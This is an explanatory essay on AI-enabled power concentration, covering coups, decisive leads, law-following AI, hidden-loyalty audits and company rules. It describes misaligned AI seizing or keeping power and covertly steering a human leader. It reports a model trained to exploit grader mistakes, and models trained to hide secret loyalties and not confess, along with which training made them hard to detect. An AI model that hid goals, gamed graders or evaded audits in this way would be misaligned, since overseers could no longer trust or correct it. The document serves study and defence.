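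Diversity also has disadvantages, such as the risk that one person among many might be able to destroy everything. The essay therefore gives 10,000 to a million as the best range for the number of people in power, though its author thinks the true optimum is probably higher. Having more people in power would also help each of them think better. A lone dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that flatter him, and the essay suggests that most of the benefit of having equals who argue back comes from the first ten to a hundred.

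These results depend heavily on guesses. The essay's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. At one in four, even a single ruler would have a 25% chance of being one. The model also treats powerful people as if they differed from each other as much as randomly chosen humans do, but the members of a coup would probably be old colleagues. A hundred plotters from one company might therefore add few values that their leader lacks.

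The model also does not cover AI takeover, and it treats twice as many galaxies full of good lives as twice as valuable. Someone who mostly wants people on Earth to live decently would hardly care that a dictator left distant galaxies empty. For that person, a mild dictatorship would be a small loss compared with extinction, which would destroy almost everything they value. The more ambitious someone's hopes for the future are, the less difference there may be between a selfish dictator and a paperclip maximiser.

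### Why a lesser disaster can still deserve the next researcher

When Davidson announced the coups report, he claimed that working on the problem would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people worked on it. We can check this by multiplying three factors for each kind of takeover: its probability, how much would be lost, and the share of the risk that one more person working on it would remove.

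The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that doubling the number of people working on either problem would reduce its risk by a tenth, and that one more person would achieve a proportional share of that reduction.

| | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 5% |
| Loss if it happens | 100 | 30 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 1.5 |
| People already working on it | 2,000 | 50 |
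| Share of the risk one more person removes | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| Loss that one more person prevents | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

AI takeover is almost seven times as large a problem as human takeover, but on these numbers Davidson is right, because an extra researcher prevents six times as much loss by working on human takeover. Even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the researcher still does twice as much good by working on it.

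The advantage of working on human takeover could easily disappear. If doubling the workforce reduced the risk of human takeover by 1% instead of 10%, an extra person would do more good working on AI takeover. That would also be true once more than 300 people worked on human takeover, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker hoped to see several hundred by 2027. Neglectedness is therefore a good argument for moving the next few dozen people into the field but a poor one for moving most AI safety researchers, because the advantage would quickly disappear as they joined.

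The table also treats human takeover as having no effect on the chance of AI takeover. Several people objected to this in replies to the coups report.

### Would a coup make AI takeover easier?

One critic argued that a human takeover might save humanity by ending the competition that makes AI takeover likely. On this view, if it would lose only 10% of the future's value, we should welcome it whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%. If that chance were 20%, for example, a human takeover would replace an expected loss of 20% of the future's value with a certain loss of 10%.

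Finnveden, who co-wrote the coups report, agreed that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, but not that the coup would be the main reason. Most people would oppose the plotter, so he couldn't use them to supervise his AI systems and would have to trust the systems to seize power for him. Misaligned systems could keep that power for themselves. A plotter who ends up in charge was therefore probably lucky enough to have aligned AI, which would have made AI takeover unlikely even without the coup.

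Suppose that in 20 of 100 possible worlds, AI is misaligned and would eventually take over. If a plotter attempts a coup in all 100, he gains power in the 80 worlds with aligned AI, and the loss is 10 in each. In the other 20, his AI keeps power, and the loss is 100 in each. The average loss is 28, compared with 20 without a coup. For the critic to be right, the coup would have to prevent AI takeover in at least nine of the 20 worlds with misaligned AI. The plotter would also have pushed aside human supervisors who might have caught some of the misaligned systems.

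A power grab by a few humans might prevent some AI takeovers, for instance by ending a race between companies before any of them built dangerous AI. One participant in the discussion replied that countries would keep racing just as recklessly. Finnveden thought a country with a big lead could use its AI to end that race too, but conceded that this wouldn't work if the race was close.

His argument applies best to coups in which AI does nearly everything. A president who relied mostly on human police and friendly judges would still have people to watch the AI, and could give it less control. Nobody has tested how misaligned AI would behave in a coup, and a cautious plotter might try using several separate AI systems to check each other. Still, anyone who used AI because humans would refuse to help would be removing one of the main defences against AI takeover.

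After a takeover, it could be hard to tell whether a few humans or misaligned AI had taken power. Misaligned AI might use a human leader to deal with foreign governments, and let him believe he was in charge until it no longer needed him. Finnveden treats this mostly as a question of definition. Even an AI that obeyed the leader could gradually steer him without openly disobeying, because he would depend on it to interpret his vague orders and tell him what was happening in the country.

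The two risks are therefore too connected to rank once and then work on independently. Some precautions help with both. Audits that look for hidden loyalties to a chief executive could also find goals that nobody intended, and security that stops employees from tampering with a model's training would also obstruct a misaligned AI that tried to do the same. But Finnveden warned that other measures against coups could increase the risk of AI takeover, and that this matters more to people who think human takeover is less bad. Given the losses in the table, a measure that lowers the chance of human takeover by one percentage point does more harm than good if it raises the chance of AI takeover by more than 0.3 points. For someone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the limit is 0.1 points.

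## Whether anyone could gain and keep a decisive lead in AI

A group that wanted to rule the world with AI would have to be far ahead of everyone else in AI. Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an edge in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. In 2026 the leading AI companies were only months apart, so the danger depends on whether the leader could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one and keep it.

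### Why power might stay spread out

People who doubt that anyone could keep a decisive lead in AI can point to how often the lead has changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

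Laggards also catch up quickly. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best models anyone can download had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the largest gap at 14 months. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong concluded that if the top model's lead over the others really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, this is no longer a winner-take-all market.

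If nearly everyone can use nearly the best AI, a would-be ruler's opponents can use it too. 80,000 Hours grants that competition might keep giving consumers smarter models, and that AI might make governments more transparent and direct democracy more practical. AI may also have little room to improve at persuasion or at AI research, in which case no developer could get far ahead.

Hardly anyone would gain from extreme power concentration. Even most of today's elites would lose, as would the staff of every AI company except the leader. Rose Hadshar acknowledged this as the strongest objection to her view in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She answered that people might not see what was happening in time to act together, and that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds. She also said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration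 if AI never advanced beyond its level at the end of 2025, so her disagreement with the sceptics is mostly about what future AI will do.

The figures on who leads are imperfect even as a description of the present. They count models rather than companies, so the leading model can change when a company has only replaced its own best one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, came out seven weeks apart in spring 2026, and each scored higher than its main publicly available rivals. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.00, with a margin of error of several points on each. Epoch AI runs its own tests, but some scores rely partly on results that developers reported themselves, and it warns that developers may have picked the flattering ones.

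### How a few months could become a large lead

The opposing argument, that one company could gain a decisive lead, relies on an intelligence explosion. The first company to automate its research could run far more AI researchers than its rivals, and those researchers would build better ones.

Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and automating its research makes progress ten times faster. By the time B reaches the same point four months later, A has made another 40 months' worth of progress at the old speed. B is still only four months behind on the calendar, but the gap has grown from four months' worth of progress to 40. A four-month lag is reassuring now because not much happens in four months, but it might not be once research is automated.

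After that, B speeds up too. If progress stays ten times faster for both, the gap stays at 40 months' worth. If A's progress keeps accelerating, the gap widens further, and if A reaches a limit, B catches up. A could also use its temporary lead to gain a more durable advantage. It might earn enough to buy most of the world's AI chips, or it might lobby for rules that favour it or sabotage its rivals.

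### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could turn a lead in AI into dominance by growing faster, without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop it.

The arithmetic is easy if we assume fixed growth rates. Suppose a country produces 60% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It starts with 1.5 times as much output as everyone else combined and needs 99 times as much to hold 99% of the total, so the ratio has to rise 66-fold. Each year the ratio is multiplied by 1.30/1.03, so:

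years needed = ln(99 ÷ 1.5) ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 18

The table repeats the sum for other invented growth rates.

| Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's | Years to 99% from a 25% share | Years to 99% from a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 87 | 64 |
| 30% | 3% | 24 | 18 |
| 100% | 3% | 9 | 6 |
| 30% | 25% | 145 | 107 |

The starting share matters much less here than the gap in growth rates. But the leader's faster growth is an assumption in the table, and rich countries have mostly grown at similar rates for a long time. American output has stayed several times British output because both economies have doubled roughly every 30 years.

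Davidson expects a gap because AI and robots would let a country turn output directly into more workers. At present a richer country can't quickly produce more people, but with enough AI it could use its extra output to buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, and the biggest economy would grow fastest. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

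In the simple version of Davidson's model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else together produces 40 and grows at 4%. The leader has only 69% of total output after ten years and 86% after 15. It passes 99% about a year and a half later, when its economy is doubling every three weeks. Whether a leader could pull that far ahead therefore depends largely on whether growth could ever get so fast. Davidson thinks it plausible that both AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks, but no economy has come close to growing at that rate.

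### What the leader would need

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If growth depends on size and the other three-quarters trade with one another, they form the bigger economy and outgrow America. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could pull away. Davidson thinks AI might get it there. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is more than everything, so he presumably means that American output would rise eightfold relative to everyone else's.)

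No country makes everything it needs. If America suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. In one of Davidson's examples, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level, but America still produces more than half of the world's remaining output and so keeps its lead. It could also avoid most of the damage by withdrawing gradually, or by threatening to withdraw and demanding better terms.

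Davidson finds copying a much more serious obstacle. Others can imitate technologies that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think with, and he says this graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A foreign company can pay to use a model and train its own on the answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. In the last row of the table, where copying lets everyone else grow almost as fast as the leader, the leader takes more than a century to outgrow them.

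The leader's own companies would make its lead harder to keep. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An American system might therefore teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history, while Chinese companies tried to make those sales instead.

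A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson overrated copying. The commenter argued that once AI systems replace the human researchers, no employee would know the secrets or could be a spy, and that it should be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than a whole industry of people. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. This is a good argument about stolen research, but it is weak for robots and chips because other countries can study them once they own them.

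A majority might also hesitate to set a precedent that could later be used against some of its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people joined together to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure the members, and that a single country needn't worry because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

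He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block copying. He sees two likely candidates. The first is the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output and could extend their limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Power would then be shared among dozens of governments rather than held by a handful of people. The second is a small group that had already seized power in America and could order its AI systems to block any sale that helped foreigners. Outgrowing the world would extend such a group's power after a coup, so the argument gives little reason to think the group could take power in the first place.

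Davidson also thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could do it. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital. His own estimate for the period just after artificial general intelligence is about one doubling a year. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, and a rival would almost certainly catch up before then. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion came first. The company would also have to prevent governments from intervening, which they would have obvious military reasons to do.

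Even if somebody gained a lead in output, it might not last. Once the leader had discovered all useful technology, it would stop growing and the others would catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could claim resources in space before then. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country with 90% of world output that captured 90% of the remaining energy would hold a permanent advantage. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could capture nearly all of that energy. 80,000 Hours is also unsure whether the first to arrive could defend their claims, or whether latecomers with faster probes could overtake them.

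### Whether AI research feeds on itself yet

A few months' lead is much less dangerous if AI doesn't greatly accelerate AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure this effect. It examines whether better AI could keep accelerating progress even with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed computing power.

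Their test traces the effect of extra research effort through one round of the loop. They estimate that 1% more effort makes AI algorithms about 1% more efficient, because both have lately roughly tripled each year. That efficiency gain raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. If each extra point made AI research 15% more productive, 0.065 points would add about 1% to research effort, and the loop would sustain itself. Below 15%, each round adds less than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

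They then estimate the actual gain per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

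So the loop was not self-sustaining on these numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But the calculation is rough, because it relies on a survey and on a guess about how much AI companies spend on each part of their research. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

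Several bottlenecks could stop AI from continuing to speed up its own development. AI can suggest many experiments, but running them requires expensive chips. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. AI may also be able to improve only some parts of the research process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them almost free but can't improve the other. The total cost falls from $100 million to about $50 million, and further improvements to the first step barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary bursts of progress "growth spurts" and think they are likely.

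AI might also improve much faster at work that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics, than at strategy or running factories. A company could then have a very large lead in software and still be unable to dominate other fields. Local politics could also slow AI companies down. Communities blocked at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

However, 15% is not a safety limit for power concentration, because a growth spurt could multiply a company's lead even if it later faded, and someone could use a temporary lead to seize power. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could create large gaps in power, and that rapid change might give political elites a temporary advantage that they could use to capture institutions.

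### Who can use the best systems

Public rankings are less informative when companies withhold their best systems. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected partners before releasing it publicly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the pre-Mythos monthly record. This use of restricted access was benign, since the partners were finding bugs to fix them, but it suggests how much a few organisations could do with a system that others lacked.

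The practice continued later in the year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. These limits keep hacking tools away from criminals, but they also widen the gap between what the public can use and what the companies can use.

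Competing is also expensive, which suggests that few organisations can stay at the frontier. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI. But four companies spending heavily to compete with one another is evidence against a monopoly. The gap between countries is steadier than the gap between companies. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American.

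### Control inside a company

Even if five AI companies remained equally capable indefinitely, each could come under the control of fewer people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar expects AI to let organisations like these run with fewer people. Competition between companies would do little to prevent this and might encourage it, because a company that replaced its staff with AI could move faster.

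There is very little public evidence about this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the figure is roughly right, the change over six months is large, but it measures how much of the work AI does, not who directs the AI. A company where Claude led 90% of the research could still have hundreds of people able to inspect the work and object to it, while a company with a lower percentage could have one executive with unrestricted access.

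Companies could publish much more useful figures, such as how many people can use an unreleased model without its usual limits, whether anyone can do so without leaving a record, and how many people must approve a change to its training. Without these figures, outsiders can follow the competition between companies month by month but can only guess how many people control each company.

### What would change people's minds

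Sceptics should worry if one company stayed on top for more than a year, particularly if its lead in index points kept growing. They should also worry if a company reported well-measured gains in research productivity of more than 15% per index point, or if the best downloadable models went from four months behind to 12 months behind. On Davidson's argument, the most alarming sign would be a leading country giving up profitable foreign sales to stop others from copying its technology.

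It would be somewhat reassuring to people who fear a decisive lead if a company automated most of its research and its rivals still matched its new abilities within a few months. It would be even more reassuring if a shortage of chips stalled progress after the researchers had been automated, since rivals could then catch up. Neither result would show who held power inside the companies, and close competition between five firms would be little comfort if a single person controlled each firm.

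## What can be done, and how it could backfire

Nobody has tried any of the proposed remedies against a real attempt to seize power with AI, so people disagree about whether the problem can be solved. 80,000 Hours is hopeful partly because so few people would gain from extreme power concentration and partly because some concrete measures already seem achievable. But the economic pressure to automate may be too strong to resist, and a president or chief executive may be able to remove a safeguard they find inconvenient.

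A safeguard therefore has to keep working even if the people it is supposed to restrain try to undermine it. The table lists the main proposals, most of which come from 80,000 Hours.

| Remedy | What it would make harder | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law | Using automated forces or officials in a coup | Legislatures, government buyers, AI companies |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Building AI that secretly serves one person | AI companies and their large customers |
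| Tighter security inside AI companies | Tampering with a model's training | AI companies |
| Shared access to the best systems | Keeping much better AI than everyone else | AI companies, perhaps under a legal duty |
| Several suppliers for government | Controlling a state through one company's AI | Armies and government agencies |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Gathering power without anyone noticing | Legislatures |
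| Data centres in more democracies | Controlling most of the world's computing power | Host governments and AI companies |

Most of these measures are aimed at coups. They would do little for workers who lost their bargaining power because machines had replaced them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

In the most developed proposal, *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break important laws for them. They define agents as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it could get their principal into trouble, and so would break it if they were sure nobody would find out.

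Fear of prison and lawsuits restrains human officials but wouldn't restrain software. In one of the article's examples, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight, and an angry warden forges a doctor's note to stop it. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person", the state may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note.

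AI agents that obey illegal orders could help an elected leader become a dictator, because they would not refuse to take part, whereas soldiers and officials can. Agents that follow the law would restore this check, as long as the leader could not replace or retrain them.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless their developers can show that the agents follow the law rigorously. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that governments should verify this before handing over any power. Courts could also set aside government orders from henchmen, and the government's own agents could refuse to deal with any agent without a certificate. The article suggests chips that would run only certified agents. That would be hard to evade, but whoever issued the certificates could then decide which AI anyone could use.

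There is some evidence that law-following AI is technically possible. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, whereas current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. But a model that understands the law may not obey it, and a model that can identify illegal orders can also identify what it would have to hide. Research on the problem is at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss it, and does not try to state a consensus.

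### When an order only looks lawful

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the government's AI agents to freeze the opposition's bank accounts a month before an election. His lawyers cite a statute that seems to allow it. Eight months later the supreme court rules that it doesn't, but by then he has won the election. A law-following agent would have had to decide whether to comply on the day of the order, before the court ruled.

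An AI agent could use its own judgment about what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this would sometimes lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, and that an agent willing to act on them could destabilise the legal system. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. American federal judges already do something similar when they apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled.

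The prediction would have to exclude some considerations. An agent shouldn't treat an order as legal because the president is likely to issue a pardon or a particular judge takes bribes. Prediction also fails for the many rules that bind the executive branch but that courts are unlikely ever to rule on.

Even a perfect predictor would need a rule about how much doubt to tolerate. Suppose an agent refuses an order only when it thinks a court would probably strike it down. It would carry out an order with a 40% chance of being illegal. If a president gave ten such orders, the agent would carry out all ten, and on average about four would be illegal. If the chances were independent, the probability that all ten were legal would be about 0.6%. If the agent instead refused any order with at least a 5% chance of being illegal, it might block a lot of ordinary government business.

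A sensible compromise would be for an agent to tolerate less doubt about whether its action is legal when a court couldn't undo the damage later. It might stop a disputed payment at once but wait for a judge before helping to arrest a member of parliament. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question of how rigorously agents should follow the law to future research, though they say agents should probably be able to take some actions that might be unlawful.

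The American constitution adds a difficulty, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the president's lawyers declare an order legal, it is unclear whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to follow a different interpretation. Giving judges the final say would concentrate power in a different way. If one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of all these agents overnight, that judge would be far more powerful than any judge today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

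Law-following AI would also not stop a leader who changes the law first. A ruling party with a large enough majority could legally pack the courts and postpone elections, and the AI agents would help, whereas some human officials would resign. The proposal is therefore a much better defence against a sudden coup than against the slow dismantling of a democracy.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

An agent that follows the law in every test could still have a secret loyalty that appears only when it matters. In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted would score well with the automated graders used in training, even if that meant exploiting the graders' mistakes. For example, the model had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes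 with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. This suggests that outside auditors may need access that companies don't normally give. Four teams and one model are a small sample, though, and the researchers had no reason to destroy the evidence in the training data, as a real plotter would.

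*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with an AI system as the auditor. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained it not to confess. The auditor investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the investigated model to continue.

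Results varied widely around those averages. In ordinary conversation, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Detection also depended on how the behaviour had been trained. When the researchers had instilled it with documents that described it, the best tool found it in more than 80% of runs. When they had used examples of the behaviour and the stronger of their two methods for preventing confessions, the combination a plotter would choose, the tool gave hardly any advantage.

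In this study, tools that examined a model's internal workings helped the auditor less than the best prompting tools did. This weakens the case that auditors always need the model's weights. But the better prompting tools still required more control than a normal chat window offers, such as the ability to remove the chat format.

The auditor was a small model with a limited budget, so a better one might do well even on the harder cases. But it started with the information that every model had something to find. Suppose auditors check 100 real models, one of which has a secret loyalty. They have a 58% chance of detecting it, but they also raise false alarms about 10% of the other 99. On average, they would raise about ten false alarms and 0.58 true ones, so about one alarm in 18 would be genuine. An executive whose model did have a secret loyalty could plausibly dismiss the alarm as another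 mistake.

Audits are still among the more promising remedies, because researchers can measure whether audits are improving. Companies would have to give auditors access, and a large customer such as an army could require this before buying.

### Spreading out access and supply

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI capabilities widely when this is safe, and with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't, so that a small group can't keep them to itself. Companies already give some powerful systems to selected partners first, which shows that limited sharing is practical, but the companies choose the partners. A legislature that wanted to use a system to scrutinise the company, or the president, would need a legal right to it and staff who knew how to use it. Each extra user would also give spies and criminals another chance to steal the system.

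Buying from several suppliers would stop one company's AI from running a whole government, but the effect on the risk of a coup is more complicated. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of building a secret loyalty into its systems. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all of the army's AI is compromised. With five, the chance that at least one supplier's AI is compromised rises to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but usually only a fifth of the army would be affected.

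A fifth of the systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, so adding suppliers could increase the danger unless the loyal systems would resist. Contracts could require them to resist, and could prevent either the company or the government from having too much influence over the systems afterwards.

Building data centres in democracies outside the United States would make it harder for one government to control most of the world's AI. This would work only if the host countries could keep the data centres running without permission from Washington or an American company. A data centre in Norway adds little protection if a chief executive in California can switch off its models. More sites would also mean more places from which someone could steal a model's weights.

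Transparency rules and whistleblower protection are the most conventional proposals. Companies would have to disclose what their best models can do, how the companies use them, and which rules the models follow. Employees could report a conspiracy without losing their livelihoods. These measures are most useful while AI companies still employ a lot of people, so a law passed after automation might protect few people.

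### What companies tell their models

O'Keefe and colleagues found that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Some of the companies' published rules deal with seizures of power more directly.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a broader approach, ruling out the use of OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life,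 and forbidding the models to act illegally.

These rules address almost exactly the danger the coups report describes, and, unusually, they apply to the companies' own leaders. But a company can rewrite its rules, and an executive who wanted a disloyal model could train one that had never followed them. Anthropic's constitution also covered only its general-purpose models, so a specialised model for a military customer might follow different rules. 80,000 Hours wants people to test such documents for loopholes. It would be more reassuring if outsiders could also confirm that the models a company uses internally follow its published rules.

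### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over whether an AI supplier can limit how a government uses its product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the dispute became public in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

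On 3 March the Department of War barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain under two separate laws, and Anthropic sued. The courts ruled differently on the two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had acted unlawfully under one of them, which requires the supplier to have a bad motive. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law requires only a reasonable belief that the supplier is a risk, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent too.

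The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised.

The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, though other government agencies can still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ.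 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

People who worry about power concentration have reason to sympathise with both sides. An army shouldn't depend on AI that a private company can quietly change, because an executive could abuse that ability. But if only the department decides what counts as authorised, a supplier can't protect the public by refusing when the department orders something terrible.

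The dispute also shows that one company's refusal is a weak safeguard. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also lets a department replace a company that objects on principle. And if a developer designed its agents to refuse illegal orders, the department might call that a supply chain risk too. A statute requiring every supplier's agents to refuse such orders would deal with both problems, and the limits would come from an elected legislature instead of a company's terms of use.

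### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all this. It is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies how auditors should test.

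None of the four commitments in the White House's AI accord mentions people who might use AI to seize power. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. Still, auditors examining a model's alignment might happen to find a secret loyalty, and a board committee would give them someone other than the chief executive to report it to.

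However, the companies' promise to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended" does not rule out a chief executive secretly designing a model to serve him. The accord also puts no limits on what the government does with AI. It would be more relevant to power concentration if the companies asked auditors to look for hidden loyalties and to report to someone whom neither the chief executive nor the president could dismiss. The signatories left room for this by saying it might make sense to turn their commitments into law as the technology develops.

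### How prevention could make things worse

A published plan for preventing a coup has to explain how the coup would work. 80,000 Hours worries that such explanations could give ideas to people who want power, and it considers detailed descriptions of the threat easier to misuse than audits or transparency rules. Publishing audit research also carries some risk. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training methods, and their results show which kind of training makes a hidden behaviour harder to find. Publishing this work was probably still worthwhile, because defenders need realistic examples to practise on and an insider at a leading company could probably work out the training methods anyway.

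Warnings could also start a scramble for power. Suppose a general thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will seize control. He counts being ruled by the rival as a loss of 100, and the risk and disgrace of seizing power first as a loss of 20. His expected loss from waiting is 10, which is less than 20, so he waits. If he reads alarming reports and comes to believe the chance is 30%, his expected loss from waiting rises to 30, and he moves first. The rival has read the same reports and may be making the same calculation.

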